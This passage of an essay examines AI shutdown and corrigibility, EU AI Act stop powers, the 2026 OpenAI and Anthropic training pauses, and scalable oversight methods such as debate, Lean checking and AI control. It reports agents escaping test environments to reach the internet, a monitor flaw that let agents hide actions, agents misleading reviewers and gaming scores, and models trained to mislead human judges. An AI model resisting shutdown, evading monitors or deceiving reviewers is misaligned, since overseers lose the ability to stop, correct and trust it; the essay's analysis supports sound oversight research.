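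The main objection to corrigibility is that it describes a desirable agent without a known way to build one. Eight years later, Ryan Carey and Tom Everitt reviewed the field and found no algorithm that made agents accept correction across even the plausible toy examples. A later variant, causal indifference, gives the agent a reason to keep the system stoppable, but no reason to tell people what they need to know to use the shutdown button well.

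*Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) addresses the narrower problem of preventing an agent from learning to avoid interruptions. It describes a warehouse robot that gets a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying in a box from outside. It rains half the time, and then a person has to switch the robot off and carry it inside, so it gets no reward. Trips outside therefore earn at most 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors, although the owner wants the boxes brought in.

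Their remedy is to treat the interruption as a temporary change in the robot's own behaviour instead of an event in its surroundings, and to have the robot learn as if nobody would interrupt it again. Some learning methods already do this. Q-learning estimates the value of the best next action, whatever the robot actually did next, so forced stops do not distort its estimates in the long run. A similar method, Sarsa, learns from the action the robot actually took, so forced stops bias its estimates, but a simple modification fixes this.

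This result assumes that the designers have given the agent a correct reward function, which is the assumption most likely to be false when somebody needs to stop the agent. The proofs also concern what the agent learns in the limit, after it has explored its surroundings thoroughly. Orseau and Armstrong say it is unclear whether their approach extends to policy-search methods, which adjust behaviour directly instead of estimating the value of each action. Developers mostly use these methods to train today's language-model agents.

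The philosopher Elliott Thornley looks for the solution in the agent's preferences. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates Thornley's central theorem, which covers agents that choose consistently and care only about results, so tampering with the shutdown button does not matter to them in itself. Such an agent will reliably prevent a shutdown if it prefers what would happen if it kept running, and will cause one if it prefers what would happen after a shutdown.

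Thornley therefore proposes agents that have no preference between a longer run and a shorter one. Such an agent prefers a good five-hour shift to a bad five-hour shift, but has no preference between a five-hour shift and a two-hour shift, and picks between them at random. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also argues for such gaps in an agent's preferences, starting from a game in which a person sends the agent a shutdown instruction along with her preferences.

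Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents this way in 2026. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button that made the run longer. They learned to choose almost evenly between short and long runs, and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in either.

Thorstad objects that this reduces performance too much. Suppose a short run yields one coin and a long run yields 100. An ordinary agent presses the button for the long run and collects 100 coins, while Cullen's agent presses it half the time and averages about 50. Thorstad compares the reasoning of Cullen's agent to that of a tax dodger who notes that not paying will leave him richer whether or not he goes to jail, but forgets that not paying makes jail more likely.

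How much this matters depends on who decides how long the agent runs. The retailer's manager ends its access at six o'clock, so an agent indifferent to working until seven loses very little. An agent that has to keep a research project going for months would lose far more, and companies will probably want to give such work to the most capable systems. The evidence so far also comes from agents in toy grids, which are much simpler than a language model with an email account.

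Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, set out what an agent would have to satisfy, whatever its design. Their example is a chatbot that earns its reward from the time people spend talking to it. It might steer the conversation so that a user never asks it to stop, or open a new chat window after she has. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

- **Obedience:** when the person asks it to shut down, it does, along with any agents it has created.
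- **Vigilance:** the agent ensures that the person asks for a shutdown whenever stopping would be better for her than continuing, given what she can observe.
- **Caution:** shutting it down does not, on average, leave her below a neutral level of welfare.

An agent that meets all three conditions provably will not harm its user on average. The conditions still require a good overseer, but they make the agent responsible for giving her what she needs to oversee it well. Obedience alone would not be enough, because a chatbot that obeys shutdown requests could still keep her from ever wanting to make one.

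Carey and Everitt raise the main objection themselves. Vigilance and caution both refer to what is truly good for the person. If designers could write that into a machine, they could tell it to do what is good for her, and would need a shutdown instruction much less. Carey and Everitt hope developers can approximate the conditions by other means, such as training agents to explain the consequences of their plans and to favour actions with small or reversible effects.

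Thorstad doubts that the problem is as hard as this work implies. He argues that a request to stop is new evidence, and that an agent that gives weight to what people want should treat an urgent warning as a sign that something is badly wrong. An imperfectly aligned agent may still care enough to avoid a catastrophe after an emphatic warning. He also finds that researchers have provoked shutdown resistance in some leading models in artificial tests, but that clearer instructions removed much of it. He is right that the theorems do not establish that future systems will resist. But how much weight an agent should give a warning depends on how often its overseers are right, and the limit on *e* applies to emphatic warnings too. Fifteen years of proposals have not produced a design that engineers could install and rely on, so overseers still need ways to stop a system without its cooperation.

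### Legal powers to stop

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. They must also be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or reverse its output.

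Shutdown should end in a "safe state" because stopping immediately can be dangerous. Soares and colleagues ask what shutting down would mean for an agent that is partway through constructing a building. If every machine halts at once, a crane may be left with its load over people's heads. If the agent has to make the site safe first, parts of it must keep running for hours. The stakes are lower for the retailer's agent, which should finish any refund it has already recorded as paid and start no others.

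Article 14 of the EU AI Act deals with the means of shutting a system down. Article 26 deals mostly with the right to do so, and requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to carry it out. If an organisation has reason to think a system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend its use and tell the provider.

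These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027 and August 2028. The rules will cover only certain uses, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing. An agent that settles complaints about kettles is not on the list, so the retailer's manager will have a stop function only if he arranges one himself.

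The Act gives the European Commission a separate power over general-purpose models, the kind that companies like OpenAI and Anthropic sell. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules for these models. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can then require the provider to comply with the rules, reduce a serious risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine of up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

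This gives an outside body the right to stop a model even when the developer would rather continue. The process is slow, because the Commission has to gather evidence and may first hold a structured dialogue with the provider, so it is better suited to a product with a persistent fault than to an attack that lasts three days. It also works through the market, and a ban on European sales would not have halted the agents that broke into Hugging Face, which were running in a developer's own evaluation.

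The right to shut a system down and the ability to do so can also belong to different parties. A vendor can usually switch off a model that runs on its own servers, even if the customer objects. The American memorandum of June 2026 is meant to prevent vendors from doing this to the armed forces.

### The pauses of 2026

So far, the clearest examples of people using their authority to stop advanced AI come from its developers. In the summer and autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each halted some of their own work after their agents got into systems they were not supposed to reach. Both companies made the decision themselves, without a government order.

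| | What the company halted | How long it took | What resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | Training of its latest models for release, and its largest planned training run | Announced 29 days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its agents | The training after two weeks, the large run on 28 August |
| Anthropic, summer | Outside cyber evaluations and its riskier training environments | Breaches began in April; Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July | The training environments after several weeks |
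| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models | Same day, by OpenAI's dates | Training and internal use on 1 October |

OpenAI announced the first pause on 18 August. It halted reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, reported that the company had also shifted resources towards safety. Anthropic described its pause on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

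By September OpenAI was responding much faster. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent slipped past network restrictions on 20 September and that OpenAI stopped the training run involved. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, work resumed on 1 October, 11 days after the wider pause began, so the pause would have started on the day of the incident. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer, in which case OpenAI took weeks to respond.

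During the 11 days, OpenAI had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in software OpenAI relies on, and used them to escape from closed test environments, move between systems and reach the internet. An agent could use the same methods to keep running after a stop order, since halting one machine does not stop an agent that has moved to another. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before restarting training with internet access blocked.

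The pauses are good evidence that a leading developer can stop its most advanced work and will sometimes choose to. They are weaker evidence that it would stop when it stands to lose a lot. The longest lasted weeks and affected training and testing. The work OpenAI resumed in October was training and internal use of its models, which suggests that paying customers kept their service throughout. Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra probably cost it more. No company has yet stopped alone for six months, which would give its rivals a long lead.

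Outsiders also had little say in when the work restarted. OpenAI resumed training on 1 October but did not announce it until 23 October. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had published their own findings the day before the announcement. In a pilot review earlier in the year, they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

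The power to shut a system down is worth less if the people who hold it can also restart the system before anyone has checked the repair. The retailer could require someone other than the manager who needs the backlog cleared to confirm that the fault is gone before the agent is restarted.

### How dependence raises the cost of stopping

Carey and Everitt added the condition of caution to close a loophole. An agent could obey every shutdown request and keep its overseer fully informed, but also make itself indispensable. The overseer would still have the means and the right to stop it at any moment, but she would never do so, because stopping it would hurt her more than whatever it was doing wrong.

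The effect is easy to put in numbers. The manager should stop the agent when

*chance that it is doing serious harm × harm a stop would avert > cost of stopping*

In the agent's first month, the clerks who used to handle complaints still work for the retailer, so halting the agent for a day costs £500 in overtime. If a stop would avert £50,000 of harm, the manager should halt the agent when the chance of that harm is at least 1 percent. Three years later, the clerks have left and the company has closed its telephone line, so a day without the agent costs £20,000. The manager should now halt it only when the chance of that harm is at least 40 percent.

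He may be rational both times. But gathering enough evidence for a 40 percent suspicion takes longer than for a 1 percent one, so dependence also lengthens the delay before he intervenes. The agent can take about 500 more actions during each extra hour he spends investigating.

This can happen without anyone planning it. The retailer saves money by letting clerks go, and those who stay lose practice, as the Polish doctors may have. Other software comes to rely on the agent's output, and after a while nobody remembers how the returns process worked without it. An agent could also make this worse without aiming to protect itself, if it were rewarded for solving problems quickly and found that the quickest way was to take over steps people used to do.

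Warnings of harm also tend to come when shutting a system down would be most disruptive. The complaints agent is busiest after Christmas, when the company needs it most and a fault would affect the most customers.

The retailer can make a stop less disruptive by maintaining its ability to work without the agent. It could switch the agent off for one afternoon a month and have people handle the complaints, which would keep their skills up and show the manager how much disruption a stop causes. The agent should also leave its work in a state that others can take over. Orseau and Armstrong regard planned interruptions as an open problem, because an agent that learns as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for a stop. They think the solution may be completely different from theirs.

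A second AI system, rather than the clerks, could serve as the substitute. That is cheaper than keeping staff and works well if the first system merely breaks down. But if both run on the same model, the fault that forced the manager to stop the first is probably in the second too.

Staff can serve as a fallback only while they can do the work. Carey and Everitt mention that simply switching off an AI system in charge of an electricity network could be dangerous. If the system balanced supply and demand in ways that no human operator could match, the old operators could not keep the power on, however often they had practised. The operating company would have to run a simpler control system alongside it and limit the load on the network to what the simpler system could handle. The company would then give up part of the more capable system's benefit every day to be able to turn it off.

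## Using AI to help people oversee stronger AI

The company running that electricity network would give up less if its operators could tell whether the more capable system's decisions were sound, even though they could never make those decisions themselves. Researchers call methods for doing this "scalable oversight". Most give the overseer an AI assistant to help her judge work she could not judge unaided.

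The hope is that judging work is often easier than producing it. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while, even with a calculator, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes one multiplication. The check also doesn't require trusting whoever supplied the answer.

For other work, checking is about as hard as producing. One weak line in 10,000 lines of security software can let an attacker in, so a reviewer has to understand all of it to rule out any weakness. But if somebody points to the weak line and explains how an attacker would exploit it, she may need only ten minutes to agree. Much of scalable oversight consists of giving reviewers specific suspected faults to judge, so that they don't have to search for faults themselves.

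### What a proof checker can confirm

A computer can check a mathematical proof written in a formal language such as Lean. A mathematician or an AI model states the theorem and supplies the steps, and a program confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This check works no matter how much more capable the prover is than the reader.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released mathematical results from an unpublished model, announcing them in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* counts 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results, from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Whoever checks results selected from so many attempts has to be very accurate. If the model wrote a convincing but wrong proof for each of 3,600 problems it failed to solve, a reviewer who catches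 99 percent of wrong proofs would still let 36 through. The proof checker Lean should reject all 3,600.

About 42 percent of the main results have a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The rest need expert readers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tests AI on unsolved problems, warns in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* that evaluating research papers is laborious and error-prone even for people, and it does not rely on AI to do so for advanced material. A day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because a wrong sign had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two used. It also revised fourteen others. (OpenAI credits an internal audit with finding the problems, as Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* reports, while Infobae credits outside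 experts.)

Lean checks only the statement someone gives it. Suppose the retailer's refund software comes with a Lean proof that the price minus the refund is never below zero, which the manager takes to mean that the software never refunds more than the customer paid. If the programmer declared the amounts as natural numbers (0, 1, 2 and so on), which cannot be negative, Lean defines 50 − 80 as 0. The theorem is then true of any software, including software that refunds £80 on a £50 kettle, so even a correct proof gives the manager no protection against excessive refunds.

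A Lean proof can also differ from the written proof that comes with it. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) describes a user who asked GPT-6 Astra to put a faulty proof into Lean. The proof wrongly factored x³ − x² − x + 1 as (x − 1)(x + 1)², although at x = 0 the first expression is 1 and the second is −1. Astra returned a valid Lean proof that used the right factors, so the successful check was no evidence for the user's argument.

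The same thing happened on a larger scale with OpenAI's September proof about the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow. Bastounis and colleagues found that one lemma in the paper needs four extra derivatives of a function where the closest Lean version needs five, so Lean confirmed a weaker claim. They do not say the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, Anders Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The mismatch matters little to a mathematician who cares only about the main theorem, but one who wants to build on the lemma still has to check it herself.

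Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithful translation into a formal language is, in general, harder than deciding whether an arbitrary computer program will ever finish. This is a worst-case result about all possible texts, so an expert can still read a single theorem statement carefully, and the statement is usually far shorter than the proof.

A ten-year plan for a country's schools can't be checked the way Lean checks a proof. An AI assistant could check that the budget adds up, that the cited studies exist, and that the targets for teachers and classrooms are compatible, but not how parents will respond to a new admissions policy in year six. Exam results will be hard to attribute to the plan, because the economy and the government will probably have changed by then, and there will be no way to see how the country would have done without it. People also disagree about what schools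 are for. The education minister could ask for predictions she can test within a year, but a plan that does well in its first year can still do badly over ten.

### Critique and debate

One way to help the minister is to train a second model as a critic. It reads the plan and lists faults with the evidence for each, and she decides which objections are right. Her verdicts then help train both the critic and the planner. In 2022, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, reported that people noticed about 50 percent more flaws in summaries when they had AI-written critiques. The models' ratings also suggested that they could recognise flaws their critiques left out.

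*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* reported in 2024 that an OpenAI critic model caught more bugs in code than paid human reviewers did. The critic also reported bugs that didn't exist, but people working with it reported fewer of these than it did alone. Companies have since begun using such checks routinely, often without a person judging each objection. Examples include the AI code reviews at He and colleagues' firm and Anthropic's automated check on agent commands.

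A critic's objection can be as hard to evaluate as the plan itself. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed a solution in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018), in which two models argue for opposite answers and a person picks the winner. If the plan's conclusion rests on ten claims, each of which rests on ten more, and so on for six levels, the full argument has a million claims at the bottom. In a debate, the opponent attacks the weakest of the ten claims at each level, so the judge follows a single path and has to settle only one of the million. This works if it is harder to defend a lie than to expose one.

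In that paper's experiment, a program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it 59 percent of the time, and 89 percent when two debaters chose the pixels. Akbir Khan and colleagues found in 2024 that people answering questions about a story they could not read were right 88 percent of the time after a text debate between AI models, compared with 60 percent without one. Zachary Kenton and colleagues found the same year that debate helped when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not, but gave mixed results when everyone had the same information. These experiments are better evidence that debate helps a judge who lacks information than that it helps one who lacks ability.

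Researchers have since tried debate on disputes that people already care about. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), Salman Rahman and colleagues asked people to judge claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People were up to about 10 percent more accurate with a debate than with a single AI adviser. The researchers could score these judges because experts can say whether the claims are true, but nobody could score the minister in this way.

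Another line of work addresses a weakness in the theory of debate. A dishonest debater can offer an argument with a thousand steps, one of them false, without knowing which. Her honest opponent may be sure that the conclusion is wrong but still lose because he can't find the false step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras propose that one debater break the claim into parts and the other give a probability for each part, instead of having to name the false one. They prove that an honest debater can then win with about as much computing effort as a dishonest one, provided the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those probabilities. The proof applies to idealised debaters, and a long policy argument may not meet this condition.

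### Decomposition and weak supervisors

An overseer can also divide a task until each part is small enough to judge. OpenAI tried this in 2021 with book summaries. A model summarised short passages, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. A person could judge any step by reading a few pages. The book summaries often read like lists of events, because a theme that runs through a novel may not be visible in any one passage.

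Every part also has to be right, and the parts have to work together. If a plan has 100 parts and reviewers have an independent 99 percent chance of judging each one correctly, they have a 37 percent chance of judging them all correctly. Even if they do, they can miss faults in how the parts fit together. One reviewer might approve closing small schools and another might approve cutting bus services, although together these changes would leave some children with no way to get to class.

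Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI asked in 2023 whether a strong model could learn well from a supervisor that makes mistakes. They used a model about as capable as GPT-2 to label examples, then trained GPT-4 on those labels, errors included. With an adjusted training method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above the weaker model. GPT-4 already had much of the relevant knowledge, so the labels mainly had to indicate which task to do.

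This is encouraging as long as the supervisor's mistakes are mostly random. If a supervisor consistently approves plans that flatter her, a strong student can learn to flatter. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel and colleagues, 2025) found that the gains depend heavily on the weak and strong models knowing different things, which is harder to achieve when developers train their models on similar data.

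### A contest between unequal players

In a chain of overseers, people supervise a relatively weak model until they trust it. That model then supervises a slightly stronger one, which supervises the next. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) estimates how often such chains would succeed.

They treat each link as a game. A Guard tries to catch misbehaviour, and a Houdini, usually the stronger model, tries to get past it. Each AI model gets one rating as a Guard, *G*, and another as a Houdini, *H*, on the Elo scale that chess players use:

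*probability that the Guard wins = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))*

A Guard rated equal to its opponent has a 50 percent chance of winning, and a Guard rated 400 points lower has a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9 percent.

Engels and colleagues measure general ability with a separate rating, taken from a website where people compare models' answers. They expect a model's skill at any particular game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise with general ability, and then level off. They first tested this on a game in which players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever says 21 wins. A player who can say 1, 6, 11 and 16 cannot lose, so a model that has learned this strategy gains nothing from more intelligence. An overseer would want all her tasks to have a ceiling like this that she can reach. Proof checking has one, because a sound checker rejects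 every false step, however intelligent the prover is.

They then had models play four games that resemble oversight more closely, and used the results to calculate the Guard's chances against a system 400 points above it in general ability:

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Success at a 400-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | As five villagers, find the one secret killer by discussion and voting | 13.5% |
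| Debate | Pick the right answer after three rounds of argument | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a fictional company's AI from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate looks best, but a judge guessing at random would be right 50 percent of the time. None of the four results would reassure a company that planned to rely on the method.

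These percentages are not good forecasts, however. Engels and colleagues calculated them by fitting straight lines to the models' ratings, assuming that skill never levels off and using the best number of links for each game. The Houdinis misbehaved because they were prompted to, and role-playing an escape is much easier than escaping. In the code games that models actually played, even the strongest Houdinis got little more than half of their backdoors past the weakest Guards. More capable Houdinis wrote more backdoors that worked but did not hide them better.

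In the games Debate and Wargames, more capable models made better Guards but hardly better Houdinis, the attackers. In Backdoor Code, greater capability helped the Houdini more. A company that can choose how to check its systems should prefer checks where greater capability helps the Guard more than the Houdini.

The same formula shows when a chain is worth building. Suppose the strongest system is 500 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in either role. The result then depends on how large an advantage a Guard has over an equally capable Houdini:

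| Links in the chain | No advantage | 200-point advantage | 600-point advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 15% | 64% |
| 2 | 4% | 18% | 78% |
| 3 | 2% | 16% | 79% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 11% | 76% |
| 10 | under 0.1% | 3% | 66% |

Adding links to the chain of oversight makes each step smaller and therefore safer, but the chain fails if any link fails. When a task gives the Guard no advantage, a longer chain only adds chances to fail. Engels and colleagues multiply the links' success probabilities as if they were independent, but in practice a model that got past its Guard would then guard the next model.

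Companies would have to repeat the process for each new generation of models. If each generation carries a 5 percent chance of permanently losing control, the cumulative chance passes 50 percent at the fourteenth generation. At three generations a year, that takes less than five years.

### Automated researchers with a scoreboard

In the most encouraging recent experiment, AI agents tried to correct other models' behaviour. For *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose ten kinds of bad behaviour that public benchmarks measure, including deception, flattery and obeying disguised harmful requests. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score from a separate evaluator. Five agents worked on each problem for up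 to 48 hours and could read one another's results.

For all ten behaviours, the best-scoring method also improved the model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. The gains held on models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also paid 28 researchers with experience in AI safety to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven behaviours for which the researchers proposed one. The comparison favoured the agents, because the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results, while each agent score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

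In another trial, a weaker model, Claude Sonnet 5, wrote training data for a stronger one, an early version of Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, this raised Opus's score on an automated behavioural audit to 65 percent. The released version, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. But the two models were close in general ability, at 156 and 158 on an index that Chen and colleagues used to compare them. The audit also supplied the score, so Sonnet did not have to judge by itself whether Opus was behaving well.

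The experiment shows that agents can find fixes quickly once people have chosen good measures, but because of how it was scored, it doesn't show whether anyone can oversee work that no benchmark measures. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this, and cite an argument by Aleksandr Bowkis and others that automated researchers are more dangerous where flawed human judgment would let their errors pass. There is no benchmark for a failure that nobody has thought of. Failures that appear only over days of work are expensive to measure, so progress on them may be slower than progress on capability.

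Some agents cheated despite strict rules. Chen and colleagues' monitor flagged 39 of 1,601 methods (2.4 percent). In 26 cases an agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score by chance, and in eight it had tried to mislead the reviewer that approved its plans. None of the 39 became a reported method. But the monitor ran on Opus 4.8, as the agents did, so the figure includes only the cheating that one copy of the model detected in another.

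### Shared faults, collusion and persuasion

An assistant with the same blind spots as the system it checks adds much less protection than its test results suggest. Suppose a system makes 100 serious mistakes a month and its checker overlooks one in ten, whatever their cause. Ten get through, and a second checker of the same quality would cut that to one. But suppose half of the mistakes come from a misunderstanding that the system and both checkers share, so neither checker catches them. The first checker then lets 55 through, and adding the second still leaves about 50.

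This kind of overlap appears to be common. Elliot Kim and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on one large set of tests. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when different companies had made them. Buying the checker from another vendor therefore helps less than one would expect. It is better to add checks that do not depend on a language model's judgment, such as Lean or the payment company's records, but these exist mainly for work that was already fairly easy to check.

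A capable system might also persuade its checker to cooperate with it, or two debaters might agree to deceive the judge. Engels and colleagues leave this possibility out of their debate game. Defenders of debate reply that training can reward each debater only when the other loses, so neither gains by keeping quiet about the other's lie. This is persuasive if the models pursue those rewards, but copies with a common goal might help each other instead.

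Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues suggested a different safeguard in *AI Control* (2023), for cases where a company has to use one copy of a model it doesn't trust to check another. The company adds programs with backdoors it planted itself to the ones the checker reviews. A checker that lets the other copy's backdoors through will probably also let some of the planted ones through, which shows the company that the checker is unreliable. The method fails if the checker can tell which backdoors came from the other copy.

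The hardest problem is that the person who makes the final decision can be misled. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024), Jiaxin Wen and colleagues trained models on human approval and then tested how well people judged their answers. The models got better at convincing people but not at the tasks. After the training, people accepted wrong answers more often, by 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and 18 on programming problems. They had only a few minutes for each answer, so people with more time might do better.

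Debate should help here because the judge also hears from someone with a reason to expose the trick. Khan and colleagues found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. But their debaters could quote the story that was hidden from the judge, and a tool confirmed which quotations were genuine, so the truthful side had evidence the judge could trust without trusting the debater. In an argument about how schools will change over ten years, both sides would mostly offer predictions.

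### What the person at the top has to know

A committee of five physicists now faces this problem with a proof that few people could follow. On 26 October 2026, OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of modern physics, has a sound mathematical basis. Hindustan Times reports that the proof is 1,147 pages long and that the committee wants to be convinced it is correct before releasing it. Reading it once at ten pages a day would take nearly four months. If somebody supplies a Lean version, a computer could check the steps, but the physicists would still have to read the definitions and the final theorem closely enough to know that the theorem is the claim physicists care about.

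An overseer who relies on AI assistants has to understand the question she is asking them in the same way. The retailer's manager can let software prove that his refund program obeys a rule, but he has to know that the rule covers refunds larger than the price. He doesn't need to understand the proof himself, but he does need somebody who knows how subtraction works in Lean.

The overseer also has to know what each check covers and how often it fails. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, looked at thirty of OpenAI's October manuscripts in his field. Only seven seemed relevant to him and only one had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Labeling the whole batch "AI-verified" would have hidden both facts. For checks that rely on an AI's judgment, the overseer can estimate the failure rate by planting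 known errors and counting how many the AI misses.

The minister can test the assistants by planting a false budget figure in the school plan, or a proposal that contradicts another chapter. She can't test them this way on a forecast about year six, because nobody knows the right one. She should therefore ask them which conclusions depend on such forecasts, and have people who did not work with the assistants look for any they missed. Where the plan depends on a forecast that nobody can check, she could try the plan in a few districts before closing any school that would be hard to reopen.

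## Whether authority without understanding is still control

A club chess player lets a strong computer program choose her moves, but keeps the right to take over at any point. She knows she wants to win, and she can recognise a loss, because anyone who knows the rules can see a checkmate. But she doesn't know when she should take over, because if a fault makes the program play a losing move on turn 20, she may not notice until turn 40.

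Setting objectives requires an overseer to know what she wants, auditing requires her to recognise a bad result, and using shutdown authority well requires her to know when a course of action is going wrong. When the machine is far more capable than she is, she usually loses the third of these abilities first, because she has to judge the course of action before its results arrive.

She can recognise bad results for longer, but that depends on the work. A lost chess game is obvious. But suppose the retailer's AI system negotiates a supply contract whose combined terms prevent the company from changing suppliers three years later. An auditor could read every clause and find nothing wrong, and when profits fall in the third year, she might blame the economy.

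The overseer's knowledge of what she wants outlasts her other knowledge, because it doesn't depend on understanding the system. But turning it into instructions gets harder, because a more capable system has more options that she never thought to rule out.

*Limits of Safe AI Deployment* cites a definition of control as "the capacity to initiate, constrain, circumscribe, or terminate action". By this definition the chess player is in control, because she can end the program's play at any move. Economists have studied, in companies, whether that capacity is worth much without the knowledge to use it.

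### The boss who can only ratify

Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over what is decided. Shareholders formally control a board of directors but have little influence over it. Top executives may dominate the board, yet they often approve whatever their divisions propose. A superior can always overrule a subordinate, but she doesn't if he knows much more than she does and wants roughly the same things.

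Suppose the retailer's owner has an AI system propose a buying plan each season. There are several possible plans, and some would do serious damage. The model works as follows:

- With probability *E*, the owner works out what every plan is worth. She then picks the best one for her, which earns her *B*.
- If she learns nothing, the system may still know. It does so with probability *e*, and it recommends the plan it ranks highest. That plan earns her α*B* on average, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how far their interests agree.
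- If neither knows, they do nothing.

When the owner is uninformed, she accepts the recommendation, because she expects to gain something from it and might pick a disastrous plan herself. Before the cost of investigating, she can expect to earn

*EB + (1 − E)eαB*

(The system's "interests" here are whatever its training has led it to favour. The calculation doesn't require it to want anything as a person does.)

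In this example, the best plan is worth £100,000 and the system is informed 90 percent of the time. The table compares an owner who keeps the final say with one who has permanently given it up, so that the system's choice stands whenever the system is informed.

| Chance that she is informed | Agreement (α) | With the final say | Without it | What the final say is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.9 | £90,500 | £86,000 | £4,500 |
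| 50% | 0.2 | £59,000 | £23,000 | £36,000 |
| 5% | 0.9 | £81,950 | £81,500 | £450 |
| 5% | 0.2 | £22,100 | £18,500 | £3,600 |

Losing nearly all her knowledge of the business can leave the owner less than 10 percent worse off if their interests mostly agree, but it costs her more than 60 percent of her earnings if they mostly disagree.

The last column equals *E* × *e* × (1 − α) × *B*. The right to decide is worth most when interests diverge, which is when an owner hopes to rely on it, but its value is also proportional to her chance of being informed. Aghion and Tirole likewise note that authority over a decision matters only when both sides know its consequences. An owner who is informed 5 percent of the time gets a tenth of the protection she had at 50 percent, whatever the terms of her contract with the vendor.

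Trust can also keep her uninformed. Full knowledge of the plans would add £19,000 to her expected earnings if she believes that α is 0.9, and £82,000 if she believes it is 0.2. She would therefore pay a consultant £40,000 to analyse the plans only if she already doubted the system. If she trusts it wrongly, she never buys the analysis that would correct her, and she will not see the mistake in her accounts unless she knows what a better plan would have earned.

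All of this assumes that an uninformed owner gains on average by approving the system's plan. Suppose instead that the plan will either earn her £100,000 or lose her £2 million. She should approve it blindly only if she is more than about 95 percent sure that it will be profitable. At 90 percent she should refuse. Her formal authority then gives her real protection against the loss, but she also gets nothing from the system.

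Aghion and Tirole describe a solution in a footnote, which works only if the system can give the overseer evidence she can verify. She can then refuse to approve anything until the evidence rules out the ruinous plans. She still won't know which of the remaining plans is best and will have to accept the system's choice among them. But she can prevent the outcome she fears most, even though she could not have written the plan she approves.

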